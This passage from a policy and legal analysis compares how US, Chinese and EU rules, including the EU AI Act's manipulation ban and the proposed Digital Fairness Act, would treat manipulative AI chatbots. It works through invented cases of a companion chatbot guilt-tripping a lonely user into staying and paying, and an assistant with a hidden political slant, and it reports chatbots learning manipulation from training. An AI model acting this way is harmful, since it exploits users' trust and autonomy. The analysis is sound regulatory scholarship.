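Such a test measures symmetry, which is only part of neutrality. Two essays of equal length and warmth would pass even if the model had picked strong evidence for one side and weak evidence for the other. Symmetry can also conflict with truth-seeking, because a truthful model will give unequal answers when most of the evidence on a factual question supports one side. Someone then has to decide whether those unequal answers are biased.

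In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supports the aim of unbiased AI in government but finds the enforcement weak. Vendors evaluate themselves, and the memorandum does not require an independent test. Agencies need to amend existing contracts only where practicable, although most large developers already had contracts. Hickok also objects that complaints about a model usually go to the company that sells it. The memorandum partly addresses this by directing agencies to set up their own process for staff to report bad answers.

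Hickok's main example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. A coalition that included her own organisation told the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa and its use of arguments from Holocaust deniers. As of March 2026, she writes, the administration had taken no action and was expanding Grok's use, including on a Defense Department platform with more than three million users. The exemption for national security systems may cover some of that use, but xAI also had a contract to supply civilian agencies. Although Hickok is a party to this dispute, the case shows how much discretion officials have when a principle has no fixed test, since they can overlook one model's bias and threaten another company's contract over less.

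### Who should choose a model's values

The best argument for governments prescribing values to AI models is that developers will otherwise choose them, and voters cannot remove a developer who chooses badly. Cheong and colleagues preferred public institutions for the same reason.

*价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value Embedding and Procedural Defence"), by the Fudan University researcher Xin (2026), develops this argument for companion chatbots by comparing China's draft rules with laws in New York and California. On Xin's account, the American approach treats AI as a neutral tool and lets users decide what kind of relationship they want with it, so the law intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. China's approach assumes that users are vulnerable and that their attachment to a chatbot also affects the people around them, so it asks developers to build values into the design. The federal order complicates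 this contrast, because the US government also tells developers what their models should value when it is the customer.

The US order can also be defended on the grounds that a government needs reliable tools for its own work and can reasonably refuse to pay for a chatbot that adds political opinions to a summary of benefit claims. A company that dislikes the order's conditions can still sell to other customers, whereas a company that cannot complete filing in China cannot offer its service to the public there.

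Critics answer that a government is the most dangerous manipulator because it can make every provider adopt the same slant, whereas newspapers and chatbots with different slants contradict one another. Shaheed lists promoting one narrative from a position of power as a sign of manipulation, and the Chinese standard comes close to a technical specification for doing so. Freedom of thought is meant to protect people from this, but China has signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights without ratifying it, so the treaty does not fully bind China.

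The criticism applies less strongly to the American order, which leaves companies free to sell opinionated models to the public. However, a developer that wants federal contracts might adjust its public model too, because training one model is cheaper than training two. The public would have no easy way of knowing.

Researchers can study how far such rules change what people read by asking models from different countries the same political questions, but a difference in the answers would not by itself prove that the government caused it. Chinese and American models are trained on different mixtures of text, and the people who rate their answers have different views. A company may also avoid a subject out of caution when no rule requires it. Comparing two versions of one model would give better evidence, such as the version a company filed in China and the one it offers abroad, or a model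 before and after its developer won a federal contract. Researchers would need to compare what the answers leave out as well as how often the models refuse, because the Chinese standard discourages unnecessary refusals.

### The two examples under both systems

In China, the companion example would be a fairly easy case. The companion rules apply because the chatbot offers continuous emotional interaction, and its pleading when a user says goodbye looks like obstructing a user who wants to leave. This could be proved from the company's logs, without evidence about the woman's state of mind. The company might argue that "goodbye" is not a request to end the service, but the rules accept requests made by typed keywords and "other means".

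The prohibitions on dependence and manipulation also fit her case, because she withdrew from her friends and spent 1,200 euros, but violations would be harder to prove. The authorities would have to show that the chatbot made her dependent, and that paying was an unreasonable decision, not just one she regretted. For the highest fines, they would also have to link the chatbot to her depression. Even the maximum fine is roughly what the company would earn from just over twenty customers like her, and the rules themselves provide no compensation. An order to suspend the service would do more to change the company's behaviour.

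The American order does nothing for her. She bought the chatbot herself, and the order protects federal agencies as customers.

The order precisely describes the wrong in the opinion example, where the provider intentionally built a partisan judgement about tax into the assistant and users could not readily see it. A federal agency that had bought the assistant could demand a correction and end the contract if the provider refused. Nobody would have to show that any reader changed their mind, and it would not matter that every statement was true. Disclosing the slant would probably bring the provider within the exception. But the million users in the example are members of the public, so the order does not protect them unless the provider also sells to the government and decides to change the product for everyone.

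China's companion rules would not apply to a general assistant that only answers questions. The assistant would still have to pass the standard's tests, and true statements about tax would normally pass whichever side they favoured. Statements that embarrassed the government could fail, because an official might say that they harmed the national image or social stability. A slant towards the government's own tax policy would not face that objection, no matter how many people it persuaded.

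## The European Union's ban on harmful manipulation by AI

China's companion rules prohibit emotional manipulation without defining it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines its ban by several conditions, and an authority must establish all of them. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to lead people into seriously harmful decisions. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or their social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and protect people in every part of life, not only as consumers.

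The Act leaves most of the terms in these bans undefined. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives the fullest explanation of them in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission recommends reading the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

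The first draft of the AI Act covered only subliminal techniques, which work outside conscious awareness. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament added several things during the negotiations: manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, financial harm, and the exploitation of people's social or economic situation. The draft also required that a system have the purpose of distorting behaviour, but under the final text the effect is enough. Without these changes the ban would hardly apply to text chatbots, because users can read everything a chatbot writes.

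### The practice and the technique

The ban applies to placing an AI system on the EU market, putting it into service or using it. It mainly concerns providers, which develop and supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. General-purpose chatbots and open-source systems are not exempt. A provider can therefore break the ban by releasing a chatbot that is reasonably likely to manipulate people in a prohibited way, even if another company writes the instructions that cause it to do so.

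For the ban to apply, the system must also use a technique that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to notice and words hidden under other sounds. They matter more for video and voice than for text, although the Commission also lists altering a user's sense of time in ways that cause impatience and dependence.

The Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those designed or objectively aimed to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. These techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or the situation someone is in. According to Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the ban also protects people who notice an attempt to influence them but cannot resist it. The Act can therefore treat open pressure as manipulation, although Susser and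 colleagues would not.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. A chatbot's factual errors, often called hallucinations, may fall outside this category if they are incidental. The Commission is most willing to excuse them when the provider has warned users about the system's limits and built in safeguards, and when the system is neither intended nor used for sensitive subjects such as health, education or elections.

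A campaign that instructs a chatbot to win votes would struggle to use this excuse, even if it never told the chatbot to lie. In the persuasion experiments, GPT-4o made more inaccurate claims when researchers told it to argue with facts. A provider that knows of these results cannot easily call the errors incidental.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

The word "purposefully" suggests that someone must have meant to manipulate people, but commentators disagree about whether the Act requires this. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the ban as applying only when a provider or deployer intends to cause significant harm. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) concludes that no human intent to deceive is necessary, and the Future of Privacy Forum also thinks the ban applies without intent to manipulate.

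The European Commission's guidelines clearly support DLA Piper's reading. Under the guidelines, neither the provider, the deployer nor the system has to intend harm. The ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", for example because they learned to manipulate from their training data or from human feedback. Nobody has to aim to distort people's behaviour either, as long as the system has that effect.

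The provider's conduct still matters, because incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce harm. An authority therefore has to assess how careful the provider was, regardless of its intent. This is close to the reasonable-person test of Susser and colleagues. The Court of Justice could still disagree with the Commission and require a human purpose, because "purposefully" is in the binding text. But that reading would exempt manipulation that a chatbot had learned by itself.

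### Material distortion

The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, a test that comes from EU consumer law. This means appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A minor influence is not enough. The Commission includes effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, but Article 5(1)(a) itself requires a decision.

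An authority needs sufficient indication that an AI system can distort behaviour, but does not have to prove that the system has already changed anyone's decision. The indication may come from scientific research, such as randomised experiments, or from information about the system's real-life effects.

The authority normally considers how an average member of the affected group would react. If the manipulation is highly personalised, or mainly harms especially vulnerable people, the authority may instead examine the effect on a particular individual.

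### Significant harm and its cause

Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Act sets no minimum sum and requires no diagnosis. The Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it accumulates, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Different kinds of harm can count together, so a financial loss too small to be significant by itself may matter alongside an illness.

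Several of the Commission's examples involve chatbots:

| Chatbot | Commission's view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates a friend or relative to run a scam | Can fall under the ban | It deceives people and causes them significant harm |
| Gives health advice that pushes users into dangerous exercise | Falls under the ban, even if the provider did not intend it | Users could suffer heart attacks, and the provider took no adequate precautions |
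| Makes users emotionally dependent on a companion | Can fall under the ban | Dependence could lead to suicidal behaviour or harm to others |
| Offers a human-like companion that users find engaging | Outside the ban | Serious harm and unhealthy attachment are unlikely |
| Uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking | Outside the ban | The discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it |

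The two companions in the table differ mainly in what is likely to happen to their users. A company may not know in advance which one it is selling, and the same companion could be harmless for one person and disastrous for another.

The smoking example is more surprising because subliminal influence is the clearest way to bypass someone's judgement. The Commission says the ban protects autonomy, but it accepts this loss of autonomy because the outcome is good.

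The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour, and between that behaviour and the harm. The harm need not have happened yet if it is reasonably likely. The Commission asks whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what the company did to prevent it. A company is not responsible for outside factors that it could neither foresee nor control. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life.

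### Lawful persuasion

The ban does not apply to lawful persuasion. According to the Commission, a persuasive system may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it explains its objectives, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people free to judge for themselves. Manipulation is mostly covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense.

Consent can also make a difference. For example, a language-learning system may use subliminal techniques if its users understand this and freely agree. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, and a company that complies with other laws, such as data protection law, is more likely to be persuading people lawfully.

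The Commission describes persuasion at its best. It says that persuasion aligns the interests of both sides, which is often untrue of a salesperson or an election campaign, and few advertisements explain how they work. So a lot of everyday influence fits neither its description of persuasion nor its description of manipulation. The ban still doesn't cover most of this influence, because it does no significant harm. In practice, the harm threshold therefore protects ordinary persuasion at least as much as the definition does.

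### Exploiting vulnerable people

Under Article 5(1)(b), an authority must show that the system exploited a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or show that the system impaired an informed decision. The requirements of material distortion, significant harm and a causal link still apply.

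The Commission's examples include a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, a therapeutic chatbot that steers people with mental disabilities towards expensive medical products, and a system that simulates human emotions and encourages unhealthy attachment in children.

Loneliness does not count as a specific social situation, because anyone can experience it. This is an important limit on the protection of companion chatbot users, who may be lonely. The Commission notes that exploiting loneliness can still violate Article 5(1)(a), but the authority must then also prove the technique and the impaired decision.

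### Telling users that they are talking to AI

Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and enforcing it does not require proof that a missing notice caused harm. Violations carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

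The Commission regards disclosure as a way to reduce deception, but a company that discloses its use of AI can still violate the manipulation ban. Disclosure would also add little in the two invented examples. The woman in the companion example presumably knows that her companion is a chatbot, but the pleading continues anyway. In the opinion example, users know they are talking to AI but not that the provider has given it a political slant.

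### The companion example

If the companion chatbot is on sale in the EU, the company has placed an AI system on the market. The chatbot's appeals to guilt are probably a manipulative technique, because they exploit the woman's attachment just as she is trying to leave. The ban can apply even though she is aware of them. If the chatbot claims that it will suffer without her, that claim may also be deceptive. The company could argue that the pleading was incidental, but that would not be very plausible if its logs recorded months of pleading and it did nothing.

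The authority does not have to find an instruction to manipulate her, because an effect on her behaviour is enough. Material distortion is harder to prove, because the authority would have to link the pleading to her decisions to stay, to pay and to see less of her friends. The company would argue that the average user can resist, since needy appeals had only a small effect in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

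The authority could reply that a companion adapts to each user, and could examine her case individually. Messages in which she wrote that she wanted to stop but felt too guilty would be strong evidence.

Her depression would very likely count as significant harm, and the lost friendships and the 1,200 euros add to that harm. The company would probably dispute that it caused her depression, using the Commission's own example of a user with troubles in their personal life. But the authority does not have to rely on her case alone. If research or the company's data indicated that the pleading was reasonably likely to make some users dependent and ill, the ban could apply even if the cause of her illness remained uncertain.

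Article 5(1)(b) would help her less. She is an adult, loneliness alone does not qualify her for its protection, and nothing suggests that she is poor or belongs to another protected group. Depression can be a disability, but the Commission uses that term for long-term impairments. The chatbot would also have to exploit her illness, not merely cause it.

### The opinion example

The provider of the slanted assistant has placed it on the market and tuned it to influence opinions. Whether the provider has used a prohibited technique depends largely on disclosure. The assistant looks like lawful persuasion if users know about the slant, but if they don't, its objective is hidden and it no longer fits the Commission's description of persuasion. True statements are not a complete defence, because the Commission takes EU consumer law as a guide, and under that law a company can mislead people by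 the way it presents accurate information.

A shift of three points probably does not count as material distortion, because it looks like the minor influence that the Commission excludes. Users who crossed the midpoint of the scale have changed a decision only if they then act differently than they otherwise would have, for example by changing their vote or signing a petition.

Even if the authority could show that the assistant changed people's decisions, the case would fail for lack of significant harm. The Commission recognises that manipulation can harm society and treats the number of people affected as relevant. But it says that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case, so a million negligible effects do not add up to a significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum makes a related point about data protection law, under which political targeting could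 have a "significant effect" on citizens without causing significant harm. A case under Article 5(1)(b) would also fail, because the same harm threshold applies and the assistant does not target a vulnerable group.

### Fines, authorities and complaints

Companies have had to obey both bans since February 2025, and the Act's provisions on penalties have applied since 2 August 2025. But the rules for enforcing the bans began to apply only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). In May 2026, nine months after the deadline, member states were still choosing the authorities that would enforce them.

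The maximum fine for breaching the bans is €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As JURIST explains, national authorities can also require a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system, generally within 15 working days. A company that makes a single companion app might fear withdrawal more than a fine. The bans do not provide for compensation, so victims have to rely on separate liability laws.

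National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans much as they enforce product safety law, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

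The AI Office would therefore handle the opinion example if the assistant ran on its provider's own model. A national authority would normally handle a companion app built on another company's model.

People who complain to the AI Office must give their names. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes a separate tool that lets people with a professional connection to a provider report violations anonymously. This could be particularly useful in manipulation cases, since employees can see system prompts and internal tests that users cannot.

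By early December 2026, four months after enforcement began, no investigation or decision under the manipulation ban appears to have become public, though authorities may be examining complaints confidentially.

### The Commission's 2026 review

The European Commission must consider every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs changing. In its first review, of 20 May 2026, it looked for practices that undermine EU values or fundamental rights and that neither Article 5 nor other EU law adequately covers. It asked member states for their views, used a public consultation, and analysed 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. The incidents came from a database that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development compiles mostly from media reports.

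Most member states at the relevant meeting saw no need to change the list, and nine confirmed this in writing. They pointed out that enforcement had not yet begun, so there was little experience to learn from.

The consultation received 547 responses, including 150 from companies and five from consumer organisations. Just over 10 per cent proposed further prohibitions. But the Commission counted respondents who did not comment as satisfied with the existing list, so the consultation is weak evidence of support for that list.

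Several respondents raised concerns about companion and mental health chatbots, and one member state asked whether therapy chatbots should count as high-risk, a category with extra duties. The Commission answered that the most harmful chatbots may already fall under Article 5, and that those designed to recognise emotions may count as high-risk. It added that disclosure, platform regulation and data protection law also offer protection. It decided to monitor companion chatbots closely over the coming years and collect more evidence. It will also monitor addictive design.

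Waiting is reasonable while nobody has tested the ban. But news reports are more likely to cover a suicide or a fraud than someone's gradual withdrawal from friends. Users who blame themselves may also never complain, so authorities monitoring for such harm will detect it only if they actively look for it.

The review also mentions political disinformation. The Commission plans to clarify whether some of the AI systems involved count as high-risk because they are meant to influence votes. The assistant in the opinion example might fall into this category if the tax question went to a referendum. The main duties for such systems will not apply until 2 December 2027.

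The Commission found a possible gap concerning AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Such systems are used to abuse the people depicted but do not manipulate their behaviour, so the manipulation ban does not apply. The Digital Omnibus added specific prohibitions, including one on "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement AI Act*, these prohibitions start on 2 December 2026.

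A provider violates these new prohibitions if it intends its system to produce such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Authorities do not have to prove distorted behaviour or significant harm.

### Manipulation as a risk of the underlying model

The Act also regulates the models that chatbots run on. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks to the public or society. Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that signatories must assess. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later.

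These duties suit the opinion example better than Article 5 does, because a developer has to look for the risk even if no user has been harmed. The developer could measure how far its model shifts opinions and how often the model uses manipulative techniques, as Google DeepMind's researchers did with Gemini. But a developer can assess and reduce the risk of mass manipulation without promising neutral answers about tax. A slant of three points on one question may also be too small to count as a systemic risk.

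Another gap is that the duty to assess systemic risks applies only to the most advanced models, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that special training can make a small model persuasive too.

Users also have few ways to complain about these duties. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for companies that build their own systems on someone else's model. PPC Land reports that the AI Office's general complaint tool does not accept complaints about a model provider's duties.

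### Whether the ban is too narrow

Critics object that the Act requires too much proof before it protects anyone. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependency "feeble". The Future of Privacy Forum also considers the threshold high and some of its elements very subjective. As long as significant harm is unlikely, a company can pressure or mislead its users without violating Article 5, though it may violate other laws. The ban therefore leaves much of the problem unaddressed for anyone who objects to manipulation because it damages autonomy.

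The best defence of the harm threshold is that a wider ban would also cover ordinary persuasion. Without the threshold, officials would have to decide whether a charity appeal, a campaign message or an affectionate goodbye had appreciably impaired someone's judgement. Companies facing fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover would avoid anything doubtful, and some might stop their chatbots from discussing politics at all. A government could also use the wider ban against opinions it disliked.

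That defence is convincing for a general ban on manipulation, but it does not rule out narrower prohibitions. The nudification ban covers a specific practice and needs no harm threshold. The EU could similarly prohibit companion chatbots from pressuring users who say they want to leave, much as China already does. An authority could check compliance by saying goodbye to the chatbots in tests, and the rule would not restrict political argument or advertising. A duty to disclose political tuning would be a similarly narrow rule for the opinion example.

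## The proposed Digital Fairness Act and consumer protection law

Since 2005, the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* has combined a general rule against unfair practices with a list of practices that are always illegal, including particular kinds of pressure. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing it with the Digital Fairness Act, which would add rules on manipulative design, addictive features and AI agents. In September, the Commission had proposed a separate law to protect children online, the KIDS Act, which covers companion chatbots.

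Both are proposals, so no company has to follow them yet. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to negotiate the texts and may change them considerably.

### How the existing directive treats manipulation

The directive's general clause prohibits a practice if it falls short of the care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader ("professional diligence") and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to. The AI Act borrowed this distortion test, but the directive applies it to a "transactional decision", such as buying or keeping a product. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, the directive does not require significant harm.

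More specific rules prohibit misleading and aggressive practices. An aggressive practice can involve undue influence, which means using a position of power to pressure consumers in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. The rule can apply to open pressure, such as an obvious guilt trip. It also matters whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

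For practices on the directive's blacklist, an authority has to show only that the trader used them, not that they affected consumers. The blacklist has banned one kind of guilt trip for two decades. A trader may not tell consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy. That entry does not cover a chatbot that says it will be lonely without its user, because the chatbot is not claiming that a job or livelihood is at risk. The general clause might cover the chatbot's message, but the authority would then have to show the message's likely effect on consumers.

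### The average consumer and the personal message

Consumer protection law presumes that the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Under this standard, a trader is not liable when one credulous person misunderstands an advertisement that nearly everyone else understands. The standard works well for posters, because everyone sees the same advertisement.

A chatbot may tailor a message to one person, using what she has told it about her fear of letting people down. The average consumer never receives that message and might dismiss it. If most users can ignore a chatbot's emotional appeals but a few cannot, a company could earn most of its money from those few and still argue that the average consumer was unaffected.

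When a practice foreseeably affects only a clearly identifiable vulnerable group, courts judge it by its effect on an average member of that group rather than on the average consumer. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, which isn't binding, a highly personalised practice can be judged by its effect on the single person who received it. In a 2024 case about the lender Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair consumers' decisions, but it kept the average consumer as the standard.

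The proposed regulation would also change the definition of vulnerability. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and the new text adds any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable.

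Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), is less satisfied. She argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can infer these states from people's behaviour. Under the new wording, a recent bereavement would probably count as a grave circumstance, but ordinary loneliness, the state most likely among users of companion chatbots, might not.

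### From a directive to a regulation

Member states had to write the old directive into their own laws, which produced 27 national versions of the rules. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), formally COM(2026) 1100, is a proposed regulation that would apply directly and replace them with one. It would keep the directive's substance, including the general clause and the blacklist, and apply to any trader that targets consumers in the EU.

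The Commission wants to investigate some large cross-border cases itself, which it can only do under rules that apply directly. A separate enforcement reform, reported by Benton (2026) in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, would let the Commission fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For coordinated cross-border cases, the reform would also require national law to allow fines of at least 4 per cent of turnover in the countries concerned.

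Sibony and colleagues consider the title "Digital Fairness Act" misleading because the proposal would govern unfair practices in physical shops as well as online. The digital rules are in one chapter, and breaking any of them would automatically be an unfair practice. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes as short for a law that requires companies across the consumer internet to redesign their products.

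### Manipulative interfaces

Article 10 would prohibit traders from designing or running online interfaces in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles that of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries. But Article 25 applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. The new rule would apply to every trader with an online interface, including sellers of companion apps.

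A new part of the blacklist would ban specific "dark patterns", interface designs that trick or pressure people. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, counts 62 entries on the whole list, ten of them dark patterns. These ten include creating a false impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. Domínguez de Olazábal also mentions fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. She supports this part of the proposal because, although existing law often prohibits such tricks already, regulators have had to prove unfairness case by case while the tricks spread.

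The Commission could add further dark patterns to the blacklist through delegated acts, which let it update parts of a law without a full legislative process. Sibony and colleagues approve, but want the power to cover the whole blacklist, not only its digital section. The EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for Parliament and Council, so companies may dispute whether the Commission can add a complete ban this way.

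It is less clear how far these rules would apply to conversations with a chatbot. Most familiar dark patterns involve buttons, pop-ups and menus, but a chatbot's interface consists mainly of the text it generates. An authority could reasonably argue that a company is running a manipulative interface if it lets its chatbot send messages pleading with users not to leave. The company would reply that Article 10 covers screen design, not the content of answers. If Parliament and the Council want the rule to cover chatbots, they could specify now that generated messages are part of the interface.

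### An off switch for addictive features

The two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*). Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act names autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Adults would have the right to switch such features off. According to Stanciuc (2026, *Digital Fairness Act*), the duty would cover features designed to encourage such use and features that a company could reasonably foresee encouraging it.

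The proposal also states that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. This matters for chatbots because a company can profit from prolonging a conversation without selling anything at that moment. Holding people's attention, as a television cliffhanger does, would not be enough to breach the general clause, which would still require the practice to appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.

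The Commission considered switching addictive features off by default but decided against it, partly because it feared disrupting business models and making services less pleasant to use. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen defended the decision by saying that many adults like streaks in sports and language apps. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, objected that technology companies had asked for exactly this and predicted it would become another "stupid cookie banner".

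In the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that people opt in. Earlier that year, 86 campaign groups and more than 100 academics called for binding rules (MLex, *EU digital fairness law should tackle dark patterns, addictive design, groups say*, 2026). According to Albert, Sax and Helberger's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), one reason individual choice may be a weak protection is that companies know far more about their users than users know about them.

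An off switch works less well for a companion chatbot than for a video feed, because a user who feels too guilty to say goodbye may feel just as guilty about switching off part of the character's personality. Pleading with users to stay should be off by default, because few people would choose it, and those who enjoy a clingy character could still turn it on. Domínguez de Olazábal also wants the text to state that offering an off switch does not excuse manipulation that other articles prohibit.

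### AI agents that buy things

The clearest rules on AI concern software that can make contracts for a consumer, such as an agent that orders groceries. The first time people used such a system, they would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, only certain purchases or none, and they could change their choice at any time.

If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask the user to confirm, even if the user has chosen not to confirm anything. The law firm William Fry calls this a duty of loyalty written as a product specification in *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026). Radsch complained that chatbots owe their users no such duty. This rule would create one, but only for purchases, and not for financial services.

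Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück and one of the experts quoted in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), considers the rules on AI shopping agents especially important and says they fill a gap left by the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. An authority could enforce the disclosure rule by comparing the provider's payment records with what the agent told its users, without having to decide whether a recommendation was manipulative.

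The proposal does much less about personalised persuasion in general. Article 12 would prohibit advertising based on profiling when the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or when the profile uses sensitive data, such as data on health or political opinions. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 omits it. A chatbot that used a customer's loneliness to sell her a subscription might therefore comply with Article 12, although it could still violate the rules on aggressive practices.

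### The KIDS Act and companion chatbots

The KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September 2026, deals with relationships more directly. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) reports that it would require providers of AI companions that minors can access to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would also apply to general-purpose chatbots that meet the proposal's definition.

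Roeingh asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider can test for harm that may appear only after months of use. A tester can quickly find out whether a chatbot claims to miss its user, but it is much harder to find out whether that claim makes a fourteen-year-old dependent, and the answer will differ from child to child. The word "likely" at least means that an authority would not have to wait for a particular child to become dependent.

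For children, the KIDS Act would also ban the addictive features that adults could switch off. Domínguez de Olazábal told Ströbele Romero that practices that harm everyone should be illegal for everyone, and that rules only for minors will lead to age checks in more places. The KIDS Act and the Digital Services Act would both take precedence over the Digital Fairness Act where they overlap with it.

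### The Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the closest equivalent to the general clause is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh the injury.

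Manipulation through true statements fits neither category easily. It may not mislead anyone, and a company can argue that users could avoid the injury by closing the app. Under the agency's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, although financial loss and health risks can.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they test for harm to children and teenagers and how they make money from users' engagement. An inquiry like this can produce evidence that outsiders cannot get, such as internal test results. But it imposes no penalties, and the agency would have to bring a case or negotiate a settlement to make a company change its product.

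The FTC's case against Amazon shows the value of specific rules. The agency accused Amazon of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and making it hard to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion civil penalty. The agency relied partly on a statute that requires clear terms, express consent and a simple way to cancel online subscriptions. It generally cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first violation under Section 5 of the FTC Act alone. No comparable federal statute governs how a chatbot responds when a user says goodbye, though some states have passed chatbot laws.

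### What a blacklist can and cannot catch

A blacklist shortens cases because an investigator can use an app, record a banned practice and fine the company. Companies also know beforehand what to avoid. The general clause leads to longer arguments about diligence, average consumers and likely effects, but it can cover a trick that nobody had thought of when the law was written.

A list of banned practices is especially hard to write for chatbots, because they can express the same pressure in many ways. If the list banned the sentence "I'll be lonely without you", a chatbot could apply the same pressure with a sigh. An entry should therefore describe a situation and what the company may not do in it, such as discouraging users from leaving once they have said they want to go. Even that entry would need exceptions, for example for a chatbot that urges someone in danger to keep talking until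 help arrives.

Delegated acts would let the Commission add such an entry faster than Parliament and Council could pass a new law. They would not remove consumer law's other limit, which is that it only protects decisions people make as customers. The proposal extends this protection to decisions about spending time on a service, but someone's vote or opinion of a tax is still not a transactional decision.

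### The two examples

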